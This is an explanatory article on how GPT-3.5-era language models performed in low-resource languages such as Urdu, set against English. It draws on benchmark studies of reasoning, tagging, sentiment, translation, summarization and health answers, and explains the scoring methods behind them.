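# How well GPT-3.5-era language models handled low-resource languages such as Urdu, and what has changed since

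## What were the GPT-3.5-era models, and what is a low-resource language?

GPT-3.5 is a family of large language models that the American company OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023. A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, having learned from a huge body of writing which piece tends to come next. The first version of the chatbot ChatGPT ran on one of these models. It answered in dozens of languages, but in 2023 tests it did much better in English than in languages with little text on the internet. Researchers call such languages "low-resource" because they lack digital text, and a language can be low-resource even if it has hundreds of millions of speakers. One example is Urdu, the national language of Pakistan, which many people in India also speak.

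### The models

Most of the early tests used one of three models. The first, text-davinci-003, came out on 28 November 2022, according to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*. Developers used it through OpenAI's API, which let their programs send text to the model and get text back. ChatGPT followed later that month as a free website. OpenAI (2022) described it as a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022 and was then tuned further for conversation. The third model, gpt-3.5-turbo, was released to developers on 1 March 2023 (Fortune, 2023). According to OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, it was the same model that ChatGPT used and cost a tenth as much as the older GPT-3.5 models.

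That release let researchers run larger tests. Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023), in *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity*, tested the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT without an API and scored 30 to 200 examples per task. Lai, Ngo and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Beyond English*, collected responses between 1 March and 5 April 2023, just after the API opened. They covered 37 languages and seven tasks, and one of their test sets had more than 15,000 examples.

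The name gpt-3.5-turbo referred to different models over time. OpenAI offered a frozen version, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, while the plain name pointed to whichever version the company recommended at the time. At least three more versions followed, so two papers that both report a score for "gpt-3.5-turbo" may have tested different models. Rerunning the old tests is also no longer simple. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, gives shutdown dates of 4 January 2024 for text-davinci-003 and 13 September 2024 for gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. OpenAI scheduled the last gpt-3.5-turbo for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and by November the model was no longer on the company's list of upcoming shutdowns.

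### Pretraining and human feedback

OpenAI built these models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, it trained a model to predict the next token in a very large quantity of text, most of it from the web. A token is the unit of text a model processes, which can be a word, part of a word, or a single byte. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, … xₙ, training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to raise the probability p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁). The text is not labelled, even by language, and any Urdu the model learns comes from whatever Urdu the text happens to include. GPT-3, the 2020 forerunner of the GPT-3.5 family, had 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that pretraining at that scale produced a model that could attempt many tasks from a written instruction alone. OpenAI trained the GPT-3.5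 series on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021, according to its index of models, which Yutong reproduced in an answer on a Microsoft support forum.

Pretraining produces a program that continues text but doesn't necessarily do what a user asks. The second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, narrows that gap. OpenAI says that for ChatGPT, human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model trained on these. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message from best to worst, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly a person would rate a reply. Finally, an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization adjusted the chatbot so that its replies scored better with the reward model, and OpenAI repeated this process several times. text-davinci-003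 had the same kind of tuning, but Scale AI reports that the earlier text-davinci-002 learned only by imitating human demonstrations and highly rated samples.

### From a prompt to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an answer key. Lai and colleagues use symbols to describe how they score a chatbot's free-form replies. They write a description D of the task, such as an instruction to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They join D to an input text X and send both to the model G, which returns a reply R = G([D; X]). A program then applies a set of rules P to extract an answer in the required format, Y = P(R). Comparing these answers with the key over the whole test set gives a percentage score.

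A model can lose marks for reasons other than a poor grasp of the language. If the rules in P look for one of three labels and the reply is a rambling paragraph containing none of them, the output is invalid, and researchers usually count it as wrong. Researchers also choose the language of the instruction, so D can be in English while X is in Urdu. Lai and colleagues tried each task both with English instructions and with instructions translated into the language of the test by Google Translate. They also cleared the conversation before every query so that earlier questions could not influence later ones.

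A model's score also depends on how much help the prompt contains. In a zero-shot test the model gets the instruction and no worked examples. In a few-shot test it also gets some solved examples. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens it could take in at once. The effect of adding examples varies from test to test. On TriviaQA, a set of English trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% few-shot. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's parameters. Fine-tuning changes them by training the model further on labelled examples of the task, usually thousands or more. Lai and colleagues tested ChatGPT zero-shot only, because they took that to be closest to how ordinary people use it, and compared its scores with those of fine-tuned models. That comparison is fair for choosing a tool, but it is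 a harsher measure of how well ChatGPT understood a language, since the other models had been trained on the task.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. It suits questions with a short list of options. For tasks such as finding all the names in a text, or copying an answer out of a passage, researchers often prefer F1, which gives partial credit. F1 combines precision (how much of what the model returned was correct) with recall (how much of the correct answer it returned):

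F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Exact match and F1 can score the same reply differently. In an early test of GPT-3 in Catalan, Armengol-Estapé, de Gibert Bonet and Melero (2021), in *On the Multilingual Capabilities of Very Large-Scale English Language Models*, gave the model a passage about American football and asked how many points a team's defence had conceded. GPT-3 replied "308 punts" (308 points). If the answer key holds only "308", the reply scores zero on exact match. Its precision is 1/2 because one of its two words is in the key, and its recall is 1 because it contains the whole key, so its F1 is 2/3. Over the full test, the same replies from the largest GPT-3 model scored 17.74 on exact match and 38.43 on F1. For classification tasks, researchers often calculate F1 for each category and take the unweighted average, called macro-averaged F1.

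Accuracy has a floor above zero when the options are few. Random guessing gets a third of the answers right if there are three equally likely options, and half if there are two. This is the chance level. To see how much of a score lies above it, suppose a model can really answer a share s of the questions and guesses at the rest. Its accuracy will then be s + (1 − s) × chance. Solving for s gives the skill above chance:

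skill = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

In a made-up test with three options per question, a model scores 80% in English and 50% in another language. The gap is 30 percentage points, and the lower score is five-eighths of the higher one. But skill above chance, where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, is 0.70 in English and 0.25 in the other language, little more than a third as much. If each question had only two options, a score of 50% would be no better than guessing.

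The formula has weaknesses. It treats every option as equally likely, so a model that always picks the same answer will seem skilled if that answer is much more common than the others. A run of invalid outputs can push a model's score below the chance level and make the corrected figure negative, even though random guessing would not stay that low for long. For open questions, the chance of a lucky guess is near zero, so the correction changes almost nothing.

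### How much of the training text was in each language

OpenAI published language counts for GPT-3's training text on GitHub. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues report that about 93% of the words were English and 0.01798%, or around 35 million, were Catalan. XLM-R, an earlier model designed for many languages, was trained on about fifty times as much Catalan. The percentages are more reliable than the absolute numbers, because the GitHub figures imply a collection of about 197 billion words, while OpenAI reported training on 300 billion tokens. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues could not find out why the totals differ, though part of the reason may be that words and tokens are different units.

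There is no such count for the GPT-3.5 models. Developers usually don't publish one, and *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) names BLOOM and OLMo, two openly documented models, as notable exceptions. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, offers an indirect clue because its vocabulary preserves traces of the text OpenAI used to build it. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates that this text was 62.6% computer code and 27.3% web pages. It puts Spanish at 0.6%, German at 0.4%, and Arabic, Persian and Turkish at 0.0% after rounding. These estimates are for the tokenizer, and a company can train the model itself on a different mixture.

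So researchers mostly fall back on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that Lai and colleagues describe as the main data behind GPT-3. By their figures, English makes up 45.9% of the archive, Hindi 0.159%, Urdu 0.0274% and Swahili 0.0077%. Urdu has 231 million speakers, including second-language speakers. English has about six times as many speakers but nearly 1,700 times as much text in the archive. Swedish has 13 million speakers and about 25 times Urdu's share.

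Common Crawl only roughly matches GPT-3's training text, because OpenAI filtered the crawl and added other sources. More than half of Common Crawl is in languages other than English, compared with about 7% of the words in GPT-3's training text. Urdu's share of the training text was therefore probably smaller than its 0.0274% share of Common Crawl. That small share may not be what limited the models, since GPT-3 wrote mostly fluent Catalan with a comparable share.

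### Where "low-resource" begins

Researchers agree on the general idea of a low-resource language but not on the cut-offs. Bang and colleagues sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, counting a language as high-resource at 1% or more, medium from 0.01% to 1%, low from 0.0001% to 0.01%, and extremely low below that. Lai and colleagues also used Common Crawl shares and kept the 1% cut-off, but their medium band runs from 0.1% to 1% and their low band from 0.01% to 0.1%, with everything smaller counting as extremely low. The table applies both sets of cut-offs to the shares that Lai and colleagues list.

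| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl | Band with cut-offs at 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% | Band with cut-offs at 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,452 | 45.8786% | High | High |
| Swedish | 13 | 0.6969% | Medium | Medium |
| Hindi | 602 | 0.1588% | Medium | Medium |
| Bengali | 272 | 0.0930% | Low | Medium |
| Urdu | 231 | 0.0274% | Low | Medium |
| Marathi | 99 | 0.0213% | Low | Medium |
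| Swahili | 71 | 0.0077% | Extremely low | Low |
| Punjabi | 113 | 0.0061% | Extremely low | Low |

On the same data, Urdu is low-resource under the first set of cut-offs and medium-resource under the second. Of the 37 languages that Lai and colleagues list, 14 move up a band under the second set, including every South Asian language on the list except Hindi. An average for "low-resource languages" can therefore cover quite different groups of languages in different papers.

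The meaning of "low-resource" can shift even within a paper. Bang and colleagues give Marathi as an example of the low-resource and extremely low-resource languages in which ChatGPT failed, but its share in the table is above their own minimum for a medium-resource language. They probably classed it as low-resource because part of their translation testing used a different definition, from Meta's translation project No Language Left Behind.

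A third approach considers labelled data as well as raw text. Labelled data is text to which people have added answers, such as sentences marked as positive or negative. Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World*, sorted languages into six classes, numbered 0 to 5, by how much labelled and unlabelled data each has. English is in class 5 and Urdu is in class 3, which is for languages with a solid presence on the web but too few labelled datasets. This shortage makes it harder to fine-tune a model for Urdu. It affects zero-shot users of ChatGPT less directly, because they supply no labelled examples, but it leaves researchers with fewer ready-made tests of the quality of ChatGPT's replies.

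## How far behind English were they in understanding and reasoning?

The gap between English and Urdu depended heavily on the task. When Lai and colleagues tested ChatGPT in March and April 2023, it scored 10 points lower in Urdu than in English at labelling parts of speech, 26.5 points lower at judging whether one sentence followed from another, and 40 points lower on commonsense questions. These tests were zero-shot, with instructions in English. Two other teams put solved examples in the prompt, and Urdu still lagged far behind on the sentence-judging task.

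### The seven tasks

Lai and colleagues published sample prompts for most of their tasks, and the examples here come from those.

In part-of-speech tagging, a model labels each word with its grammatical role. Given "What if Google Morphed Into GoogleOS?", ChatGPT labelled "Google" a proper noun and "Morphed" a verb. In named entity recognition, the model finds the names in a text and sorts them into six types, such as people, places and products. Given "john is first mentioned in a charter from 1247", ChatGPT marked "john" as a person but also marked "1247" as a product. In relation extraction, the model gets two items from a sentence and picks the relation between them from a list of 36. For "North West Coastal Highway" and "highway", ChatGPT picked "has-type".

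The next three tasks depend more on what whole sentences mean. In natural language inference, the model classifies a hypothesis by whether it follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, given the premise "And he said, Mama, I'm home", the hypothesis that he called his mother as soon as the school bus dropped him off is neutral, because the premise neither confirms it nor rules it out. In question answering, the model copies the answer from a passage, such as the age at which the American footballer Peyton Manning played in a Super Bowl (39). In commonsense reasoning, it picks the best of several options. One question is about what you need to get in the door if you are the first to arrive at work, and the options include a key, a badge and "earn money".

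The seventh task, summarizing a news article in the article's language, tests writing as well as reading. The table gives ChatGPT's scores on the other six tasks when the instructions were in English.

| Task | Measure | English | Urdu | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Accuracy | 88.5 | 78.4 | 64.8 (Vietnamese) |
| Named entity recognition | F1 | 37.2 | Not tested | 18.8 (Chinese) |
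| Relation extraction | F1 | 61.9 | Not tested | 58.9 (Persian) |
| Inference (XNLI) | Accuracy | 70.2 | 43.7 | 43.7 (Urdu) |
| Question answering (XQuAD) | F1 | 74.9 | Not tested | 37.8 (Hindi) |
| Commonsense (X-CSQA) | Accuracy | 75.0 | 34.7 | 34.7 (Urdu) |

The last three tests are translations of English ones, so every language gets the same items. The first three largely use different sentences in each language, which makes the gaps between languages harder to interpret. In relation extraction, which included no low-resource languages, English had the second-lowest score of 14 languages. Lai and colleagues suspect that the English test was harder because it was larger, with 5,461 examples compared with 1,243 in French, the next largest. ChatGPT was poor at finding names even in English, and it did worse in Chinese than in Bengali (23.3), which has far less text online. This was partly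 because it marked too many phrases as names. Of the phrases it labelled as creative works, such as films and books, 57% matched nothing in the answer key.

### Inference between sentences

XNLI gives the clearest comparison between English and Urdu, because the items are the same and the chance level is known. With a chance level of 33.3%, the formula for skill above chance gives:

skill in English = (70.2 − 33.3) / (100 − 33.3) ≈ 55%

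skill in Urdu = (43.7 − 33.3) / (100 − 33.3) ≈ 16%

ChatGPT's English score is what you'd expect from a model that could solve 55 of every 100 pairs and guessed at the other 45, getting 15 right by luck. In Urdu, it would have solved about 16 and got another 28 right by luck. The Urdu score is 62% of the English score in raw accuracy, but only 28% after removing the lucky guesses.

The 16% could be too low, because invalid outputs count as wrong. When the instructions were also in Urdu, ChatGPT's score fell to 6.3%, far below what guessing would give, so many of its outputs were probably invalid.

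Other European languages trailed English by much less than Urdu did. Spanish was 4.4 points behind, French 5.4 and German 5.7. Hindi was 21.4 points behind and Thai 25.5. Swahili was 19.9 points behind, so it did better than Urdu although its share of Common Crawl was less than a third of Urdu's.

Lai and colleagues compared these scores with those of mT5-XXL, a multilingual Google model with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task. On the same data it scored 92.4% in English and 82.9% in Urdu, a gap of 9.5 points. Its skill above chance fell from 89% to 74%. Bad translation therefore cannot explain most of ChatGPT's loss. If the Urdu sentences had been garbled, no model should have got five in six of them right, although a fine-tuned model may learn to exploit quirks of translated text.

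The comparison is uneven because mT5-XXL had trained on English examples of the task and on machine translations of them into the other languages. *mT5* (2020), which introduced the model, reports results with and without the translations, on a different part of XNLI. After training on the English examples alone, mT5-XXL scored 91.6% in English and 79.8% in Urdu, a gap of 11.8 points, which was still less than half of ChatGPT's. Adding the translations raised the scores to 92.7% and 83.8% and narrowed the gap to 8.9 points.

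The rest of mT5-XXL's advantage could have had several causes. It had been trained on the task in English and could apply what it learned to Urdu. Its developers had also increased the share of smaller languages in its pretraining data. They had over 1,100 times as many tokens of English as of Urdu, but they sampled the languages so that English made up 5.67% of the training data and Urdu 0.61%. Size mattered too, since the smallest mT5, trained on the task only in English, scored 19.7 points lower in Urdu than in English. But even that model scored 59.9% in Urdu, well above ChatGPT. The technology of 2020 could therefore handle XNLI in Urdu, though the comparison can't separate the effect of training on the task from the effect of seeing more Urdu.

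### Commonsense and reading questions

The commonsense test has five options per question, so chance is 20%. ChatGPT's skill above chance fell from 69% in English to 18% in Urdu, close to the result for inference. The best fine-tuned system in the comparison, TRT, looks up commonsense knowledge and adds it to the question. It scored 70.0% in English and 52.8% in Urdu. ChatGPT scored 5 points higher than TRT in English but 18 points lower in Urdu.

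Much of Urdu's 40-point gap had little to do with how much Urdu text is online, since languages with far more text also trailed English. Spanish, ChatGPT's best language after English, was 21.7 points behind. Polish scored 35.2%, only half a point above Urdu, even though its share of Common Crawl is about 60 times larger. Polish rose to 51.1% when the instructions were also in Polish, so mixing two languages in one prompt may have caused some of the gap.

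The reading test did not include Urdu, but it included Hindi, which is very close to Urdu in everyday speech and uses a different script. ChatGPT's F1 score was 74.9 in English and 37.8 in Hindi, and its exact-match score was 56.0 in English and 17.5 in Hindi. On the same questions, a fine-tuned mT5-XXL had an F1 score of 91.3 in English and 83.7 in Hindi.

Lai and colleagues also used a test built from Wikipedia articles in 11 Indian languages. The model has to pick a missing name from four options, for example in a sentence about the district where a politician was born, so guessing would score 25%. ChatGPT averaged 34.1%. Its scores ranged from 27.9% in Tamil to 45.7% in Hindi, except in Gujarati, where it scored 15.2% and many of its replies were probably invalid. IndicBERT, a much smaller model trained on Indian languages and fine-tuned for the task, averaged 41.1%. The test has no English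 version, so it can't measure the gap with English, but ChatGPT did little better than guessing in several languages with tens of millions of speakers.

### Adding solved examples to the prompt

Zero-shot testing might put a language like Urdu at a special disadvantage if the model can do the task but fails to work out what the researchers want. A few solved examples should help with that. *MEGA* (Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a larger scale, with 16 datasets in 70 languages and models including text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. Each prompt contained an instruction in English, then eight solved examples (four if the texts were long), then the new item. In the main version, the examples were in the same language as the item.

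On XNLI, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 76.2% in English and 49.1% in Urdu, a gap of 27.1 points. On a scale where random guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, those scores are 64% and 24%. The older text-davinci-003 scored 79.5% and 50.0%, a gap of 29.5 points. gpt-3.5-turbo scored 5 or 6 points higher in both languages than in the zero-shot study, and the gap was no smaller. The examples may have helped both languages about equally, but the prompts and test items also differed, so it's hard to be sure.

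More examples would probably not have helped much. Ahuja and colleagues varied the number of examples on two tests, in three languages each. Accuracy rose sharply with the first two to four examples and was mostly flat after eight. They also tried ten wordings of the XNLI prompt on Urdu, and the one they had already chosen for English worked best. For comparison, multilingual BERT, a far smaller model from 2018, scored 57.2% in Urdu after fine-tuning on English examples alone.

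Urdu's result was typical of South Asian languages. On a version of XNLI in 11 Indian languages, gpt-3.5-turbo scored between 47.4% (Odia and Telugu) and 55.5% (Hindi).

The gap with English was much smaller on some kinds of reasoning. On XStoryCloze, where a model reads a four-sentence story and picks the right ending from two, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 96.8% in English, 92.3% in Swahili and 91.1% in Hindi. With the same model and kind of prompt, Hindi was 5.7 points behind English on this test and 20.7 points behind on XNLI. A wrong ending to a story may be easy to spot from a rough idea of the plot, whereas a single misread word can change an answer on XNLI. But in Burmese, the model scored only 57.2% on XStoryCloze, where guessing would give 50%. On XCOPA, where the model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event from two options, it scored 97.8% in English and 59.0% in Tamil.

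Ahuja and colleagues also found that gpt-3.5-turbo scored lower in English (an F1 of 54.8) than in Swahili (64.3) or Telugu (70.9) on TyDiQA, a reading test. People wrote the questions separately in each language, so the scores come from different questions and are weak evidence that the model read Telugu better than English. The older text-davinci-003 scored 73.7 on the same English questions, which suggests that the newer model lost marks for how it phrased its answers.

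Asai, Kudugunta and colleagues (2023) used more examples in *BUFFET*, up to 16 for each possible answer on XNLI, and averaged the scores over three different sets of examples. The full benchmark covers 15 datasets and 54 languages, but they ran gpt-3.5-turbo only on a subset with 31 languages to save money. With English instructions, the model scored 60.7% on XNLI in Bulgarian, 55.9% in Swahili and 33.1% in Urdu, just below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

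That Urdu score is hard to trust, because the same product had scored 43.7% with no examples and 49.1% with eight. It also scored 44.2% in Asai and colleagues' own test when the instructions were in Urdu. Combining an English instruction with many Urdu examples probably lowered the score. The script alone doesn't explain the result, because ChatGPT scored 62.3% on a separate inference test in Persian, which uses a closely related script. The three few-shot Urdu scores range from chance to about 50%, depending on the prompt, and none is close to the English scores.

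Asai and colleagues compared ChatGPT with mT5-base, a model with 580 million parameters, about a three-hundredth as many as GPT-3. After fine-tuning on at most 100,000 English examples, mT5-base scored 54.0% on XNLI in Urdu. But it needed those English examples. On XCOPA, which has little English training data, mT5-base was at chance level (49.5%) even with some examples in the target languages, while ChatGPT averaged 76.7%. A small fine-tuned model worked better for a well-studied task in a low-resource language, and ChatGPT was often better when nobody had collected training data for the task.

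### Grammar, meaning and sentiment

ChatGPT did much better in Urdu at part-of-speech tagging than at inference or common-sense reasoning. It labelled 78.4% of Urdu words correctly, compared with 62.1% for a fine-tuned XLM-R, although XLM-R scored higher in English (96.2% to ChatGPT's 88.5%). ChatGPT beat XLM-R in 13 of the 17 languages and scored higher in French (93.2%) than in English. Lai and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had a strong command of grammar but a weaker grasp of meaning, which would explain how it could write fluently in a language and still misunderstand it.

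The suggestion is plausible, but tagging and inference differ in other ways too. Tagging is scored word by word, including punctuation, and many words nearly always take the same label, so a model can misread a sentence and still get most of its labels right. Each XNLI item is a single judgement about two sentences, so one misunderstanding can make the answer wrong. The gap in tagging might therefore have been smaller even if ChatGPT's grammar was no better than its grasp of meaning.

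Ahuja and colleagues also got a very different result for tagging. In their test, gpt-3.5-turbo had an F1 of 78.5 in English and 39.9 in Urdu, far below the 70.8 of a larger version of XLM-R. But gpt-3.5-turbo also scored 34.8 in Spanish and 76.7 in Portuguese, and those languages are too similar for its command of them to differ that much. The format of the replies is a likelier cause. Lai and colleagues gave ChatGPT a list of words and asked for a list of word-and-label pairs, having found that this worked better than a plain sentence. Ahuja and colleagues gave it a plain sentence and had it attach a label to each word with an underscore. Formatting errors can easily lower a score, but a model is very unlikely to get 78.4% by luck with 17 labels to choose from, so Lai and colleagues' higher figure is the better guide to what ChatGPT could do in Urdu.

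Results on sentiment analysis, where a model decides whether a text is positive or negative, are a stronger objection to the split between grammar and meaning, because the task depends on meaning and ChatGPT did it well in Urdu. In Asai and colleagues' test on product reviews, it scored 93.9% in Urdu, 91.8% in Bengali and 82.3% in Tamil, where guessing would give 50%. On another set of reviews, it scored 94.3% in German and 65.0% in Japanese. In Urdu it did slightly better than mT5-base, which scored 91.1% after training on English reviews and a few Urdu ones.

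So ChatGPT could work out the meaning of Urdu text when the task was easy enough. A reviewer's opinion often shows in one or two words, such as "excellent" or "broken", and a word's part of speech often depends mostly on the word itself. For inference and commonsense questions, the model must work out how the parts of a sentence fit together and then draw a conclusion. The results fit this division between easier and harder tasks better than one between grammar and meaning, although no one designed the tests to distinguish between these explanations.

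Bang and colleagues found a similar pattern in languages with even less text online. They asked ChatGPT to identify the sentiment of 50 sentences in each of four languages. It was right 84% of the time in English, 80% in Indonesian, 78% in Javanese and 56% in Buginese, a language of the Indonesian island of Sulawesi. The difference between English and Javanese is only three answers and could easily be luck, but the drop in Buginese is too large for that. Some of the drop may be because Buginese is hard for any model, since the best fine-tuned system's F1 also fell, from 92.6 in English to 70.0 in Buginese.

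Bang and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to identify the language of sentences. It was right every time in English and Indonesian, 12% of the time in Buginese, and never in Javanese. It could still classify Javanese sentences as positive or negative, possibly because Javanese shares many words with Indonesian, which has much more text online. A few shared words may be enough to judge whether a sentence is positive, but they don't help distinguish the two languages.

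## Did they write worse than they read?

GPT-3.5-era models wrote worse than they read in most of the languages that researchers tested. A few familiar words may be enough to judge the sentiment of a Javanese sentence, but to write one, ChatGPT had to supply every word in the right form and order. Translation tests compare the two skills most clearly, and the models generally did better translating into English than out of it. They also did worse outside English on tests that required longer answers, but it's harder to separate poor writing from poor reading in those results.

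### Translating in both directions

To translate a Korean sentence into English, a model has to understand Korean and write English. The GPT-3.5-era models wrote English well, so most of their failures in this direction came from misunderstanding the Korean. Translating from English into Korean mainly tests whether the model can write Korean. The two tests overlap, because a model that has never learned a Korean word will struggle with it in both directions.

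Bang and colleagues took 30 sentence pairs in each of six languages from FLORES-200, a collection of texts translated into about 200 languages. ChatGPT translated them in both directions, and a native speaker of each language checked the results.

| Language | Correct into English (of 30) | Correct out of English (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| French | 29 | 25 |
| Indonesian | 28 | 19 |
| Chinese | 24 | 14 |
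| Korean | 22 | 12 |
| Sundanese | 9 | 0 |
| Javanese | 7 | 6 |

ChatGPT translated worse from English than into it for all six languages. Out of 30 sentences in each direction, it got nine or ten fewer right for Chinese, Korean, Indonesian and Sundanese, four fewer for French and one fewer for Javanese. With so few sentences, the French and Javanese differences could be chance. ChatGPT was also so poor at reading Javanese that its writing could not have scored much lower.

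Bang and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had particular trouble writing in non-Latin scripts. These counts are only weak evidence for that, because the drop was ten sentences each for Chinese and Korean and nine each for Indonesian and Sundanese, which use the Latin alphabet.

The choice of judges may have exaggerated the gap between reading and writing, because the same native speaker checked both directions, and a Korean speaker may notice clumsy Korean more readily than clumsy English. Automatic scores also make ChatGPT's gap look less unusual. Bang and colleagues used ChrF++, which measures how many short sequences of characters and words a translation shares with a human one. For low-resource languages, ChatGPT averaged 27.75 when translating into English and 21.57 when translating out of it. The reference scores from Meta's No Language Left Behind project were 54.9 and 41.9. ChatGPT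 got about half the score of this dedicated translation system in each direction, and both scored lower out of English, which suggests that direction was harder for both. But the comparison is rough, because ChatGPT translated only a small sample.

### Comparison with the best translation systems

A larger study by Microsoft researchers did find that writing was a particular weakness of the GPT models. *How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?* (Hendy, Abdelrehim and colleagues, 2023) compared them with the top-ranked systems from WMT, an annual translation competition. Most test sets had 1,000 to 2,000 sentences. The study's main measure, COMET-22, is a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation, using a human translation as a reference.

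COMET scores for English and Icelandic output may not be on quite the same scale, so it's safer to compare two systems translating in the same direction. The table shows how far text-davinci-003 was behind the top WMT system without worked examples.

| Language | Points behind, into English | Points behind, out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −0.6 (ahead) | 0.9 |
| Japanese | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| German | 0.2 | 1.6 |
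| Russian | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Czech | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Ukrainian | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Hausa | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| Icelandic | 4.9 | 10.5 |

In all eight languages, the model was further behind when translating out of English than into it. The deficits were small in both directions for Chinese, Japanese and German. They were much larger for the study's two low-resource languages, Icelandic and Hausa (a West African language). Even so, text-davinci-003 scored higher than Microsoft's commercial translator in Hausa, by 2.8 points into English and 0.8 points out of it.

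Putting examples in the prompt helped more with reading these two languages than with writing them. With the best of the prompts Hendy and colleagues tried, the Icelandic deficit fell from 4.9 to 2.6 points for translation into English, but only from 10.5 to 8.9 for translation out of it. The Hausa deficit fell from 3.9 to 1.8 into English and from 6.5 to 5.7 out of it. A few examples can show a model what kind of reply to give but can't teach it much vocabulary or grammar.

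Human judges also rated GPT's translations well below those of the top systems in the low-resource languages Hausa and Icelandic, but about as good in most high-resource languages. Hendy and colleagues had five professionals per translation direction rate a sample of 425 items. This time, GPT's prompt included five examples.

The ratings also showed a problem with BLEU, an older measure that counts the words and short phrases a translation shares with a human reference. For Czech into English, text-davinci-003 scored 47.5 on BLEU and the top system scored 64.2, yet the professionals preferred the GPT translations. A good translation can use different words from the reference, and GPT translations into English tended to be freer than those of conventional systems, so a low BLEU or ChrF++ score is weak evidence of bad writing.

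### What went wrong in the translations

In Javanese and Sundanese, ChatGPT mistranslated words and phrases and sometimes added objects that were not in the original. Hendy and colleagues also saw invented content, especially in translations out of English. In a subtler case, the GPT model translated "the CAA", in an English sentence about refusing to accept it, as the Chinese for "citizenship law", although the sentence did not explain the abbreviation. Hendy and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text may produce fluent sentences that are less faithful to the original. That would make errors harder to notice for someone who can't read the original.

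Bang and colleagues found that ChatGPT occasionally translated an English sentence into a language related to the one they had requested. This fits with its failure to identify any Javanese sentence as Javanese, since a model that can't tell two languages apart may mix them up when writing. Nguyen and Anderson saw a more extreme version of the problem when they asked GPT-3 to translate words from Swadesh lists, which are standard lists of basic vocabulary, in 1,419 language varieties. In low-resource languages, some replies were in unrelated languages, and others wrongly stated that a word did not exist.

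When Bang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct its own translations, the ChrF++ score for low-resource languages rose by only about 2%, so the model probably couldn't fix most of its errors by checking its work.

Another possible source of errors is grammar within words, such as plural and tense endings. *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT* (Weissweiler et al., 2023) tested this with a version of Jean Berko's 1958 "wug test", which gives an invented word, such as "wug", and asks for another form of it, such as the plural. The model can't have memorized the answer, so it has to apply a rule. ChatGPT did far worse than systems built for the task in English, German, Tamil and Turkish. It was furthest behind them in English, so a shortage of training text can't be the whole reason. The weakness may still matter more in Tamil and Turkish, where a word can take so many forms that a model will more often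 need one it has rarely seen.

### News summaries

Summarizing is a less direct test of writing, because the model also has to read the article. Ahuja and colleagues tested models on XL-Sum, a collection of articles and summaries in 44 languages, using up to 1,000 articles per language. The model had to summarize each article in the language it was written in, with four solved examples in the prompt. gpt-3.5-turbo averaged 18.8 on a measure called ROUGE-L, compared with 28.1 for an mT5 model fine-tuned on XL-Sum. GPT-4 scored 19.7, only slightly better than gpt-3.5-turbo.

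ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in the model's summary and the reference summary, even if other words come between them, and calculates an F1 score from its length. Suppose the reference is "floods close schools in Lahore" and the model writes "schools in Lahore shut after heavy floods". The longest shared series is "schools in Lahore", so precision is 3/7, recall is 3/5 and F1 is 0.5 out of 1, although the two summaries mean nearly the same thing.

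The fine-tuned model had learned the length and style of the reference summaries from thousands of examples, while gpt-3.5-turbo had seen four. Bang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's summaries of English conversations were usually too long, and that asking it to shorten them raised a related score, ROUGE-1, by 8 points. Much of the 9-point deficit on XL-Sum could therefore reflect length and style. The averages also combine many languages, so they do not show how much worse the writing was in low-resource ones.

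### Answers to health questions

Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023), in *Better to Ask in English*, tested GPT-3.5 on 2,070 health questions that each had a reference answer from a trusted medical source. They took the questions from three English collections, machine-translated the material into Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, and had people check the translations.

GPT-3.5 first answered each question. In a separate prompt, the same model compared its answer with the reference answer and chose one of four labels. The table adds up the results from the three collections.

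| GPT-3.5's answer compared with the reference | English | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More comprehensive and appropriate | 1,857 | 1,651 | 1,599 | 1,124 |
| Less comprehensive and appropriate | 119 | 237 | 242 | 586 |
| Neither contradictory nor similar | 83 | 153 | 163 | 249 |
| Contradictory | 11 | 29 | 66 | 111 |

Contradictions were ten times as common in Hindi as in English, but they appeared in only 5.4% of the Hindi answers. More often, answers left things out or suited the question less well than the reference did. This happened in 28% of the Hindi answers and 6% of the English ones.

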